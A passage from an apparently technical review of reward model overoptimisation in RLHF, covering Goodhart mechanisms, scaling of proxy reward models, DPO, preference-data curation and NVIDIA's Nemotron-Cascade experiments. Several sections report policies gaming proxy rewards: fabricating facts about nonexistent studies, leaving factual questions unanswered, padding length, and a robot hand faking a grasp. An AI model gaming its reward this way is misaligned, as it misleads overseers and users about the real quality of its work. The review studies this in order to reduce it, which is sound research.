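If the noise has half the variance of the gold score, the expected gold score is two-thirds of the proxy score, so a response with a proxy score of 3 has an expected gold score of 2. Choosing the response with the highest proxy score partly selects for errors that inflate the score, so the result is worse than the proxy predicts. But the expected gold score still rises with the proxy score. This kind of noise therefore makes the initial climb less steep, which is why the researchers linked it to α, but it can't make the gold score peak and then fall.

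*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when a relationship that held in the training data no longer holds for extreme responses. If longer answers were always better in the training pairs, the proxy may learn to reward length without limit, and optimisation will produce answers that are far too long. Gao and colleagues think extremal Goodhart mostly accounts for β, and interpret the decline in β with reward model size as a steady gain in robustness.

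*Causal* Goodhart involves a feature that accompanies quality without causing it. Informative answers tend to be long, for example, but padding an answer doesn't make it informative. In these experiments, the effect would look much like random error. *Adversarial* Goodhart requires a policy that actively manipulates the proxy, which the researchers judged their models too weak to do. They advised caution in extrapolating from the formulas, which may not hold for more capable policies.

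Later theory supports the interpretation of α. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, studied an idealised form of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. They proved that for small amounts of optimisation the gain in true quality is approximately

A × √KL + B × KL

This has the same form as the best-of-N formula, with A in place of α and B in place of −β. A is the product of √2, the correlation between the proxy score and true quality, and the standard deviation of true quality. On the 2022 scale, where that standard deviation is one, an α of 0.6 would correspond to a correlation of 0.42. A perfect correlation would give an α of 1.41, which matches an upper limit that Aouad and colleagues proved for normally distributed rewards.

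Choi and colleagues also tested their formula on people's ratings of summaries, translations and stories. They estimated A and B from 30% of the rated texts and predicted the gain on the rest. Including B made the predictions more accurate. However, they only tested KL divergences up to 0.1 nats, and even choosing the better of two samples corresponds to 0.19, so their results don't show where quality peaks. B can also be positive, in which case the gain initially grows faster than the square root of the KL divergence.

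The interpretation of β is less certain. In best-of-N sampling, every candidate comes from the starting policy, which also generated the proxy's training pairs, so the chosen responses are rare but not a new kind of response. The gold reward can also fall if the proxy's errors are larger for bad responses than for good ones, even if no relationship breaks down at the extremes.

Suppose that half of a policy's responses are correct. The proxy's scores for correct responses average 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and its scores for incorrect ones average 0 with a standard deviation of 2. Of the responses that score above 1, 62% are correct, but of those that score above 4, only 6% are. Moderate selection therefore helps, but strong selection mostly picks incorrect responses that the proxy greatly overrates. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*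 (2026) analyses this mechanism for questions with checkable answers and finds that the outcome depends on which group has more of the very highest scores.

Gao and colleagues acknowledged that an unusual distribution of noise could explain the fall. A larger proxy may do better under either explanation, but a proxy that fails on unfamiliar responses needs training data that cover them, while one that scores bad responses erratically in general needs more accurate scores for all responses.

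A peak in quality isn't inevitable either. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that adds the same constant to every true score. All its scores are wrong, but it ranks responses perfectly, so best-of-N can never lower their expected quality. The review also reports a 2025 analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which quality rises steadily, rises and then falls, falls from the start, or falls and then recovers, depending on the conditions.

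### More data and equal losses

Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, keeping its size at 12 million parameters in most of these tests. More comparisons raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimisation, although the coefficients changed less regularly with data than with proxy size. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than guessing.

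The researchers tested whether more training steps alone would improve the proxies. Averaged over proxy sizes, one pass through 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.686 on held-out pairs, where guessing gives 0.693. Four passes gave 0.684 and didn't improve the gold reward. One pass through 8,000 comparisons gave 0.655 and a much better gold reward. Larger proxies improved faster beyond the threshold but didn't reach it much sooner. This last result contradicted some of OpenAI's other internal findings, so it may be specific to this set-up.

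Since a larger model and more data both lower the loss, the researchers proposed that two proxies with equal loss on held-out pairs would be equally robust, whatever their size or amount of training data. If so, a larger reward model resists overoptimisation better only because it predicts preferences better. They found "weak evidence" for this in the gold reward at N = 1,000.

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found that reward models with similar accuracy could lead to policies of different quality, which counts against the idea that accuracy determines policy quality. A more direct test partly supports that idea. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained one proxy from a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and another from a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model. The Qwen proxy learned faster, so they gave it only 3,000 comparisons. Both proxies then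 reached 79.8% accuracy on held-out pairs. They used each proxy to train a Qwen policy and a Llama policy, and took the average of two 8-billion-parameter reward models as the gold score.

At the end of training, 41% of the Qwen policy's rise in proxy score was not matched by a rise in gold score when the proxy was Qwen, and 43% when it was Llama. For the Llama policy, the shares were 61% and 66%. The two equally accurate proxies therefore allowed similar amounts of overoptimisation.

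The two proxies were equally accurate, but policies learned to exploit them in different ways, so accuracy was little guide to which faults a policy would pick up. The Qwen proxy gave high scores to confident detail, and policies trained with it made up facts about nonexistent studies, laws and companies in 97% to 100% of test questions. The Llama proxy gave high scores to answers that explained how to look something up. After training with the Llama proxy, the Qwen policy left 67% of ordinary factual questions unanswered and the Llama policy left 98%.

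### Larger policies

To test whether a more capable policy finds a reward model's weaknesses sooner, Gao and colleagues optimised policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same proxy. The larger policy started from a higher gold score and gained less, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also almost the same. They saw similar results with proxies of 12 million and 3 billion parameters.

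Two policy sizes, only a factor of five apart, are weak evidence for a general rule. Yet *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), a review of how safety-related properties change with scale, cites them as the evidence on policy size.

Newer results from Raychev and colleagues suggest the opposite under some conditions. They trained four policies, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, to write stories, using a 4-billion-parameter generative reward model that reasons before judging. The gold model's ratings peaked after about 130 training steps for the 8-billion-parameter policy and about 320 for the 4-billion-parameter policy. Ratings for the two smallest policies were highest at around 460 steps, near the end of the recorded training. With an answer-only reward model of the same size, the 8-billion-parameter policy didn't peak until step 450.

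These results don't directly contradict the 2022 finding, because they are measured in training steps instead of KL divergence. A larger policy could peak sooner by moving further with each step, but in the 2022 experiments the larger policy moved less per step. The early peak is therefore a reason to think that policy size may sometimes matter, particularly since developers now train far more capable policies than in 2022.

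### What a KL penalty changes

In reinforcement learning, a penalty on KL divergence is the usual protection against overoptimisation. Gao and colleagues tried several penalty strengths with a policy and a proxy that each had 1.2 billion parameters. For a given distance moved by the policy, the gold reward was the same at every strength. A stronger penalty made the policy settle at a shorter distance, which had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping training early.

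For a given distance, the penalty raised the proxy score, which widened the gap between the two scores. The researchers cautioned that these results might be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

Stopping early is still useful if it happens before the peak. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, which used a KL penalty, the gold reward levelled off and then fell by at most 0.1 standard deviations. In other runs, it fell by 0.067 with a penalty five times weaker and by at most 0.007 with stronger ones. The proxy score kept rising after the gold reward levelled off, so almost all of the later gain was illusory. A developer who saw only the proxy score could not tell that training had stopped helping.

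The two optimisation methods also look more alike when the gold score is plotted against the proxy score instead of the KL divergence, so the proxy score may be the better measure for comparing how much each method has optimised. Gao and colleagues did find that reinforcement learning at first needed a larger rise in proxy score than best-of-N to achieve the same gold score, but eventually peaked higher.

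### The gold model's own mistakes

The riddle about the sponge shows a weakness of the whole approach. The response chosen from 30,000 samples said that a pothole holds water. The gold model gave it 0.55, more than it gave the correct answer, so these experiments count the wrong answer as an improvement.

This matters especially for the effect of size, because the proxies came from the same family as the gold model and the largest had half as many parameters. As proxies grow, they may share more of the gold model's mistakes as well as its good judgements. Some of the decline in β could therefore reflect closer imitation of the gold model rather than closer agreement with people.

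Human labellers sometimes choose a response that only appears to be what they want, a further problem that Gao and colleagues said their experiments couldn't capture. In early work on learning from human comparisons, for example, a simulated robotic hand learned to look as if it was grasping a ball. A reward model that predicted those comparisons perfectly would still reward the trick, so making it larger wouldn't help.

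### The same curve without a separate reward model

DPO is the best known of the direct alignment methods. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that these methods overoptimise too. The researchers trained Pythia language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC. They tried seven strengths of KL constraint for each method, then used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

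The win rate rose and then fell as the models moved further from their starting point. With loose constraints, the 6.9-billion-parameter models performed best after a quarter of one pass through the data. The 2022 formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-N formula, fitted about equally well, so these results don't favour either formula.

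Under the same constraints, the 1-billion-parameter model moved much further from its starting point than the larger models, started to overoptimise almost immediately, and produced worse summaries. The largest model trained with IPO showed little or no overoptimisation. But in these methods the policy and its implicit reward are the same network, so the experiments can't show which of them needs to be large.

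Rafailov and colleagues also found that the length of a response predicted its implicit reward much more closely in the 1-billion-parameter model than in the two larger ones. They suggest that a model with limited capacity relies on simple features such as length. Correcting for length during training didn't remove the overoptimisation, so length can't be the only feature involved.

A policy trained with DPO can exploit a reward that nobody has trained separately, because the preference data include only a tiny fraction of possible responses. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, which are equally likely at first. One labeller prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and nobody has judged C. The DPO loss is lowest whenever A and B are equally likely, so a policy that gives each of them 50% has the same loss as one that gives each of them 1% and gives C 98%. Training can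 therefore shift probability to responses that no labeller has seen.

The accuracy of the implicit reward was a poor predictor of summary quality. For DPO and SLiC, it had almost no relationship with the win rate. For IPO there was a weak relationship, but it disappeared among models of the same size.

### Replications with other models

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), which mainly studies combining several reward models, reproduced the 2022 trends for size and data with openly available models. With best-of-N, overoptimisation was hard to see at feasible sample sizes until noise was added to 25% of the labels. With clean labels, the peak may lie beyond the number of samples most developers would use.

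Aouad and colleagues used a gold model and proxies from different families. They drew up to 8,192 samples per prompt, or about 8 nats, and measured the highest gold reward each proxy could reach. This maximum grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons for all three proxy sizes.

Another study tested a prediction about collecting new preferences during training. Developers often alternate between training the policy, collecting comparisons of its latest responses and retraining the reward model. Gao and colleagues worked out what their formula implies if the same total distance d is divided equally among k such rounds:

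R = d × (α − β × log d + β × log k)

The extra gold reward from using k rounds is β × d × log k. Since log k is 0.69 for two rounds, 1.10 for three and 1.39 for four, each additional round should help less than the one before. This calculation assumes that α and β stay the same across rounds and that the distances add.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. After one round, policies that had moved more than about 200 nats fell to negative gold scores. After four rounds, they kept positive scores even at those distances. As predicted, the gains shrank, and for most versions of the procedure they were small after the third round. Some overoptimisation remained in every version.

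The prediction held less well when each round continued from the previous round's policy, even though the formula assumes this setup. A policy that overoptimised early usually didn't recover, and in one version the average gold reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. The formula also assumes that each round moves the policy only a short distance, but these rounds moved it far enough to do damage. Restarting from the original policy each time was more reliable.

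Wolf and colleagues also compared proxies with 70 million and 160 million parameters, and the larger ones consistently led to higher gold scores. Both sizes are tiny by current standards. At a larger scale, *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that training with a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise the reward by making responses longer, while response length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one.

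## Is it better to enlarge the model or to improve the data?

A developer who wants a better reward model can start from a larger base model, collect more comparisons, or clean up the existing ones. Early studies disagree about which of the first two improves pairwise accuracy more. Doubling the model's size helped more in the summarisation project by Stiennon and colleagues, while doubling the data helped more in the formula from Bai and colleagues. Aouad and colleagues instead studied how much true reward a policy can gain from a given number of comparisons, regardless of which reward model is trained on them.

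### How much reward a set of comparisons can support

Their mathematical model has a large collection of possible responses, each with a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. For a given prompt, each response is admissible with probability p. The developer has M comparisons between pairs of responses, chosen without knowing the rewards or which prompt will come up. The starting policy picks an admissible response without regard to its reward, so its average reward is μ. The trained policy can use the comparisons, but its KL divergence from the starting policy can't exceed K.

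The budget limits how far above μ the policy can get, even if it knows every reward exactly. For any positive number t,

gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

The bound is lowest when t = √(2K)/σ, which gives

gain ≤ σ√(2K)

A budget of 8 nats therefore allows a gain of at most four standard deviations. This is why the coefficient α in the formulas from Gao and colleagues cannot exceed √2, or about 1.41.

The number of comparisons sets a separate limit. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are admissible for a given prompt. The data contain no information about any other response, so the policy can expect only μ from those. At best it finds the highest reward among the 2pM responses that the data do cover, and the expected maximum of that many normal draws satisfies

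gain ≤ σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM))

If M is 300,000 and p is one in a thousand, the data cover about 600 admissible responses, and the gain can't exceed 3.6σ.

Both limits apply at once, so the smaller one counts:

gain ≤ σ√(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Without the constants, the gain grows as √min(log M, K).

Aouad and colleagues also proved that a policy can come close to this limit. The developer compares every pair among about √(2M) responses, which takes at most M comparisons and reveals their full ranking. The policy then draws a random subset of the admissible ones, small enough to respect the budget, and picks the highest-ranked. This ranks only √(2M) responses, while the upper limit allows for 2M. But the logarithm of √M is half that of M, so for large budgets the two results differ by a factor of at most about √2. The same growth holds with noisy labels, because each response is compared many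 times and its share of wins averages out the errors.

The two limits are equal when K is about log(pM). A policy with a smaller budget doesn't use all the information in the data, while one with a larger budget can't gain any more from the data and risks overoptimisation. In the example, log(pM) is 5.7 nats, which best-of-N reaches with about 800 samples. Doubling the comparisons raises the budget at which the limits are equal by log 2, or 0.69 nats, so a developer who doubles the data can also double N.

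The formula is less useful for choosing K from scratch, because a developer can't look up p, which represents how well comparisons on some prompts carry over to others.

The formula also has no term for the size of the reward model. It treats any response outside the data as completely unknown, whereas pretraining already gives a model information about such responses. A larger reward model could therefore beat the limit in practice, but the theory can't predict by how much.

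### Testing the law

The experiments used the 70-billion-parameter gold model and the Qwen3 proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. For each setting, the researchers trained ten proxies on datasets of 600 to 300,000 comparisons. Each prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest 1,000. The researchers then took 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each and found the N at which best-of-N gave the highest average gold reward.

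To see how this peak depends on M, they fitted four formulas of the form a + b × f(M). The table shows R², the share of the variation each formula explains, for five of the ten settings. *Tilting* reweights the 8,192 responses by their proxy scores, which approximates reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

| Proxy | Labels | Method | √log M | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | Clean | Best-of-N | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
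| 0.6B | Noisy | Best-of-N | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 0.6B | Noisy | Tilting | 0.947 | 0.949 | 0.767 | 0.527 |
| 1.7B | Noisy | Best-of-N | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4B | Clean | Tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. They are much weaker evidence for √log M over log M, which fits almost as well with clean labels and slightly better in both noisy runs with the smallest proxy. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, log M rises from 6.4 to 12.6, and over that range √log M is nearly linear in log M. Prompt-by-prompt tests favoured √log M for the two larger proxies with clean labels, but showed no significant difference for the 0.6-billion-parameter one.

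The slow growth itself seems robust. It persisted when noise reversed a third of the labels. It also doesn't seem to depend on normally distributed rewards, since the gold scores for all four prompts the researchers examined were skewed towards bad responses.

As the dataset grows from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, √log M rises from 2.53 to 3.55. The first doubling, from 600 to 1,200, adds 0.13, or 13% of the total improvement. The last, from 150,000 to 300,000, adds 0.10, or 10%, and takes 250 times as many new comparisons. If the plain logarithm is correct, each of the nine doublings adds about 11% of the improvement. The choice between the two formulas therefore makes little difference to a developer with a dataset in this range.

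Aouad and colleagues fitted each proxy size separately, so the law doesn't show how many extra comparisons would match the gain from adding parameters. It does suggest that a developer who already has hundreds of thousands of comparisons should look for something other than more comparisons of the same kind.

### When more data doesn't help

In those experiments, the training and test prompts came from the same source. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) examined what happens when the sources differ. They trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters on four public datasets: HH-RLHF (Anthropic's conversation data), UltraFeedback, SafeRLHF, and a set of votes by chatbot users.

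More data raised accuracy on held-out pairs from the same dataset. The gain was largest with SafeRLHF, at 2.4 to 4.7 points each time the data doubled, and the 7-billion-parameter models gained less from each doubling than the smaller ones. On RewardBench, more data often made no difference and sometimes lowered the score. The choice of dataset mattered more than the amount of data. At every sample size, UltraFeedback was best for chat, HH-RLHF for reasoning and SafeRLHF for safety, and 10,000 examples from SafeRLHF beat 140,000 from HH-RLHF.

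In the formula from Aouad and colleagues, the data enter as p times M, so 10,000 comparisons count as much as 140,000 that are one-fourteenth as relevant.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern on a larger scale in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. They trained a reward model on each of 39 public datasets and another on all of them together. The model trained on the combined data averaged 68.9 over seven benchmarks, half a point less than the model trained on the best single dataset. The model trained on 100,000 votes by chatbot users averaged only 61.7, but it had the highest score on PPE Preference, which tests how well a model predicts such votes. It scored 69.4%, compared with 65.5% for the model trained on the combined data.

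Wrong labels are another possible reason why more data fails to help. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that the share of wrong labels in common preference datasets ranges from very small to nearly half. Yet Shen and colleagues found that reward models kept 79% to 95% of their best accuracy after 30% of the training labels were reversed. By the earlier formula for flipped labels, reversing 30% of labels lowers the probability that a response is labelled as preferred from 0.69 to 0.58. The reward model becomes less confident, but with enough data it still ranks the two responses correctly.

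Guessing already gets 50%, so the percentages understate the damage. A reward model that falls from 70% to 63% loses a tenth of its accuracy but about a third of its advantage over guessing. The damage also varies by skill. When *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced half of the training labels with arbitrary ones, scores held up well on safety but dropped more on reasoning and tricky chat questions.

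Random errors cancel out in a large dataset, but many real errors are systematic. If a language model labels the data and consistently prefers longer answers, the reward model learns the same mistake from each additional label. This could explain why careful curation has helped more than the experiments with reversed labels would suggest.

### Curating 40 million comparisons

By 2025, progress in open reward models had stalled, and the Skywork team suspected the data. Of the top 20 models on RewardBench, 16 used the same base model or very similar training data. The team collected 40 million pairs from public datasets, nearly all with prompts or responses written by language models, and curated them as follows:

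1. Language models describe each pair, including the type of task, whether it has an objective answer, how controversial it is and what a good response needs.
2. Annotators check some of the pairs against these descriptions. They can use search engines and language models, but must make the final decision themselves.
3. The team trains a reward model and finds the human-checked pairs that it gets wrong or is unsure about. For each one, a program fetches up to eight similar pairs from the unchecked pool.
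4. Several language models label these new pairs, using similar human-checked pairs as examples. The process then repeats, for eight rounds in total.
5. No people check the remaining 39 million or so pairs. A second reward model, trained only on human-checked pairs, helps to filter them. A pair stays if its label agrees with this model and with either the main reward model or the language models.

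About 26 million pairs remained. Fewer than 20 annotators together labelled 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week for roughly nine months, about 100,000 in total. Each label cost between $0.10 and $0.70.

The table shows the average benchmark score with different kinds of curation, before and after the eight rounds. This experiment used an earlier version of the dataset.

| Curation | Start | After eight rounds |
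|---|---|---|
| None | 70.0 | 72.2 |
| Language models and reward model only | 71.0 | 74.2 |
| With human-checked pairs | 71.0 | 79.0 |
| With human-checked pairs, and rejected labels reversed | 73.0 | 83.0 |

Human checking accounted for most of the improvement. Adding another 12 million uncurated pairs did no better than training on the initial data alone. The last row uses pairs that failed the checks, with the preferred and rejected responses swapped. These swapped pairs improved the model, which suggests that many of the original labels were wrong. In a later test, people agreed with 92% of such reversals.

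The information and tools annotators had also mattered. Their labels raised the score by 0.4 points when they saw only the conversation and the two responses, by 1.1 when they also had the descriptions, and by 3.2 when they could also use search engines and language models. Much of the benefit therefore came from checking facts and code, rather than from people's unaided preferences. The team also prioritized objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded those on which annotators couldn't decide, so this kind of curation may be less useful for predicting subjective preferences such as taste in poetry.

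### Small models trained on better data

The team used the curated pairs to train ordinary scalar reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The table compares them with older models, including INF-ORM, the best earlier open model in the team's tests. "Hard pairs" are RM-Bench pairs in which the worse response has the more attractive style. The average covers seven benchmarks.

| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | PPE Preference | Hard pairs | Average |
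|---|---|---|---|---|
| New, Qwen3 0.6B | 61.3 | 65.3 | 54.8 | 70.9 |
| New, Qwen3 1.7B | 68.3 | 67.6 | 59.7 | 75.2 |
| New, Qwen3 4B | 75.5 | 69.5 | 67.9 | 77.8 |
| New, Qwen3 8B | 78.2 | 70.6 | 70.1 | 79.3 |
| New, Llama 3.1 8B | 84.1 | 77.3 | 86.5 | 85.8 |
| Earlier Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | 71.8 | 62.2 | 49.3 | 69.1 |
| Earlier Skywork, Gemma 2 27B | 75.3 | 63.6 | 42.1 | 71.2 |
| INF-ORM, Llama 3.1 70B | 76.5 | 64.2 | 54.0 | 73.8 |

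The new 1.7-billion-parameter model beats the 70-billion-parameter model on average and on five of the seven benchmarks. Even the smallest new model matches the 70-billion-parameter model on hard pairs, so better data can correct a bias toward attractive style that a much larger model still has.

Results from Malik and colleagues allow a more direct comparison of size and data. On RewardBench 2, their reward model built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 72.8 and their 70-billion-parameter model scored 76.1, a gain of 3.3 points with almost nine times the parameters. The new Skywork model, also built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, scored 84.1, which is 11.3 points higher than their model of the same size.

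Part of that gain comes from having more data, since Skywork had 26 million pairs and Malik and colleagues had at most 350,000. But the Skywork team reports that an 8-billion-parameter model passed INF-ORM's average after training on only 290,000 curated pairs. Those pairs came from the full curation process, so 290,000 comparisons collected in the ordinary way might not give the same result.

The team also gives an example budget of $50,000, assuming $0.50 for a human-checked pair, $0.05 for one labelled by language models and $0.01 for one that only passes through the final filter. Half the budget would pay for 50,000 human-checked pairs. The suggested 500,000 machine-labelled pairs would use up the other half and leave nothing for filtering. Labelling only 250,000 by machine would leave enough to filter 1.25 million more pairs.

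Larger models still do better when trained on the curated data. The Qwen3 models' average score rises by 8.4 points from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, but the gain varies by skill. In RewardBench 2, accuracy at spotting factual errors rises from 58% to 80%, while accuracy in maths rises only from 72% to 77%. The score for treating equally valid answers alike rises from 34 to 73, still below INF-ORM's 86. Small models probably lack some of the knowledge needed to catch false claims, and preference data are an inefficient way to supply it. The largest model the team trained was a 9-billion-parameter Gemma, so we don't know whether a 70-billion-parameter model would gain as much from the same data.

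The base model mattered almost as much as size. With the same data and about the same number of parameters, the Llama model averaged 6.5 points higher than the Qwen3 model. Its 77.3% on PPE Preference would also rule out a 70% ceiling on how accurately chatbot users' votes can be predicted. Some caution is reasonable because no other model in the table gets above 71%, although the Gemma model reached 76.9%. The team removed training pairs whose prompts shared 13 consecutive words with a test prompt, so copied questions probably don't explain the score, but reworded ones could have slipped through.

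### Do the gains carry over to training?

A small reward model could score well on benchmarks and still be easy for a policy to exploit. Liu, Zeng and colleagues tested this by training two policies with four reward models. The table gives each policy's average score on four chat benchmarks.

| Reward model used in training | Llama 3.1 8B policy | Qwen2.5 7B policy |
|---|---|---|
| None (after supervised fine-tuning) | 33.2 | 40.0 |
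| Earlier Skywork, 8B | 31.6 | 45.9 |
| Earlier Skywork, 27B | 34.4 | 49.0 |
| New Skywork, 4B | 38.2 | 50.2 |
| New Skywork, 8B | 40.9 | 52.3 |

Better data improved the policies trained with the reward models as well as the reward models' benchmark scores. The new 4-billion-parameter reward model produced better policies than the earlier 27-billion-parameter one, by 3.8 points for Llama and 1.2 for Qwen. Among the 8-billion-parameter models, the new data added 9.3 points for Llama and 6.4 for Qwen. Among the earlier models, going from 8 to 27 billion parameters added about three points for each policy, although the base model also changed.

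The main weakness of this test is that language models judge the responses in these chat benchmarks and also labelled most of the training data, so the policies may partly have learned what such judges prefer. The team did compare its reward models with people's choices on a private test set. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model agreed with those choices 81.2% of the time, and GPT-4o 74.3%. But because the test set comes from the same team, it may reflect the standards of the team's own annotation protocol.

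Whether a higher benchmark score leads to better responses also depends on how the developer uses the reward model. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models with best-of-N, choosing among 16 responses per prompt, and found a correlation of 0.87 between RewardBench 2 scores and the quality of the chosen responses. The scores predicted results much less well with PPO. Besides the mismatch between base models, they found that reward models trained only on Skywork's earlier dataset did worse when the policy trained on prompts from Tulu's dataset. They recommend copying the recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of using the model itself. That would mean using good data to train a base model related to the policy, and including the kinds of prompts the policy will see.

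Other developers have also found that benchmark scores can mislead. *Nemotron-Cascade* reports that a higher RewardBench score didn't always produce a better policy, and that a reward model's vulnerability to exploitation mattered more. In Raychev and colleagues' experiments, thinking reward models did better on fixed test pairs, but answer-only ones produced better policies in most cases.

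## Does a larger or more accurate reward model train a better policy?

The most direct test is to train the same policy with reward models that differ only in size. NVIDIA did this for *Nemotron-Cascade*, its December 2025 report on a family of reasoning models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. Larger reward models led to better chat responses and somewhat better maths, but made almost no difference to coding. Other experiments have found smaller gains. In theory, even a reward model that ranks every pair of responses correctly can train a policy very slowly.

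### Four reward models, one policy

NVIDIA built scalar reward models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 chat models with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters. It trained all four for a single pass on the same 82,000 pairs of answers. Just over half came from the public datasets HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. The team generated the rest with two versions of the language model DeepSeek-V3. The weaker version answered the original prompt, the stronger one answered a slightly off-topic rewrite of it, and the reward models learned to prefer the weaker version's answer. The stronger version wrote the off-topic answers because bad answers from the weaker one would have been too easy to recognise.

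Scores on RewardBench rose with size in almost every category.

| Reward model | Overall | Tricky chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 92.0 | 85.1 | 90.5 | 95.6 |
| 14 billion | 93.2 | 87.7 | 91.6 | 96.6 |
| 32 billion | 93.6 | 89.0 | 91.8 | 97.1 |
| 72 billion | 95.2 | 89.7 | 93.9 | 98.4 |

The overall gain is only 3.2 points for ten times the parameters, but the error rate falls by about 40%, from 8.0% to 4.9%.

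NVIDIA also tried other starting models. WorldPM, the 72-billion-parameter model trained on forum votes, learned faster at first but finished about a point below the ordinary Qwen2.5 model. Qwen2.5 14B scored 93.2, while Qwen3 14B, a newer model that can reason before answering, scored 91.7 with reasoning off and 46.4 with it on. NVIDIA suspects that Qwen3's training concentrated on maths and code at the expense of general preferences.

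The policy in the size comparison was AceReason-Nemotron 7B, an earlier NVIDIA model trained mainly for maths and code. It wrote eight responses to each prompt, and the reward model scored only the final answers, not the reasoning before them. The training algorithm was GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which compares each response's score with the average for its group. The prompts came from the reward models' own training data, because training often became unstable or collapsed on unfamiliar prompts. The team left out maths and competitive programming prompts, whose answers a program can check. In early experiments, including maths prompts lowered accuracy by 2% on AIME 2025, a US maths competition.

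The main measure was ArenaHard, a set of difficult user prompts on which a GPT-4 model judges the answers. NVIDIA reported scores with and without style control, which removes the estimated effect of length and formatting. The policy trained with the 72-billion-parameter reward model had the best style-controlled score. The policy trained with the 7-billion-parameter one scored substantially higher without style control than with it, so much of its apparent improvement was in style. This fits the training curves, in which the smaller reward model's scores rose as the responses got longer.

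The policy trained with the largest reward model also scored about three points higher on AIME 2025 than the one trained with the smallest, which is roughly one more of the exam's 30 questions. Scores on coding benchmarks differed by no more than one point. NVIDIA notes that reinforcement learning adds its own random variation, which makes the maths result less certain than the difference in response length.

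Training with a large reward model can improve a policy on some tasks and make it worse on others. NVIDIA used the 72-billion-parameter reward model to train its 8-billion-parameter model, whose score rose from 70.0 to 90.1 on ArenaHard and from 59.2 to 70.2 on LiveCodeBench, a coding test, even though the training prompts contained no code. But its score on IFEval, which checks whether responses obey exact constraints such as a word limit, fell from 70.8 to 50.1. The team attributes the drop to the reward model favouring qualities that people like but that can conflict with such constraints. A later training stage, in which a program checked the constraints, raised the IFEval score above its original level.

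### Keeping training stable

NVIDIA's early runs with the 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to collapse. Besides the usual KL penalty, the team describes two remedies:

- A sequence-level loss averages the loss over the tokens of each response first, and then over responses. The usual token-level loss averages over all tokens at once, so a response with 2,000 tokens counts ten times as much as one with 200. Switching to the sequence-level loss limited the growth in response length.
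- Reward shaping subtracts the group's average score, divides by its standard deviation and applies the tanh function, which squeezes the result into the range from −1 to 1.

Shaping with tanh limits the influence of extreme scores. In a group of eight, a single outlier can be at most about 2.6 standard deviations above the average. Without tanh, such an outlier counts about five times as much as a response half a standard deviation above the average. With tanh, the two responses get values of 0.99 and 0.46, so the outlier counts about twice as much.

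The table shows the best checkpoint of each run before it collapsed.

| Run with the 7-billion reward model | Step | ArenaHard | With style control | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, token-level loss | 350 | 46.6 | 43.1 | 52.6 |
| KL penalty, sequence-level loss | 550 | 48.7 | 46.6 | 53.2 |
| KL penalty, sequence-level loss, shaping | 950 | 50.8 | 45.8 | 51.2 |

All three runs had the KL penalty, so the increase from 350 to 950 steps came from the other two techniques. Shaping added 2.1 points on ArenaHard but lowered the style-controlled score by 0.8 and the AIME score by 2.0, so not all of the extra steps were useful. Changing the loss was more useful because it improved all three scores.

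The 72-billion-parameter reward model didn't need these three techniques. Without any of them, the best checkpoint came at step 600 and scored 89.4 on ArenaHard with style control and 75.0 on AIME, compared with 89.1 and 73.8 at step 500 with all three.

These two runs trained NVIDIA's newer 8-billion-parameter model, not AceReason, so their gap of more than 40 points on ArenaHard from the runs in the table can't be attributed to the larger reward model. The change of policy could also explain some of the added stability. The comparison of four reward models on one policy is better evidence about size, and there too NVIDIA found that the smaller ones gave noisier rewards.

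### Smaller gains in other experiments

An earlier experiment found only a modest benefit from a larger reward model. *Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024) trained a 9-billion-parameter policy from Zhipu AI's GLM-4 family with reward models of 9 and 32 billion parameters. Both reward models learned from human preferences for chat and from correctness labels for maths and code. The table shows the policy's average score on five tests of maths, science, coding and general knowledge. This average was 50.7 before reinforcement learning.

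| Algorithm and responses per prompt | 9-billion reward model | 32-billion reward model |
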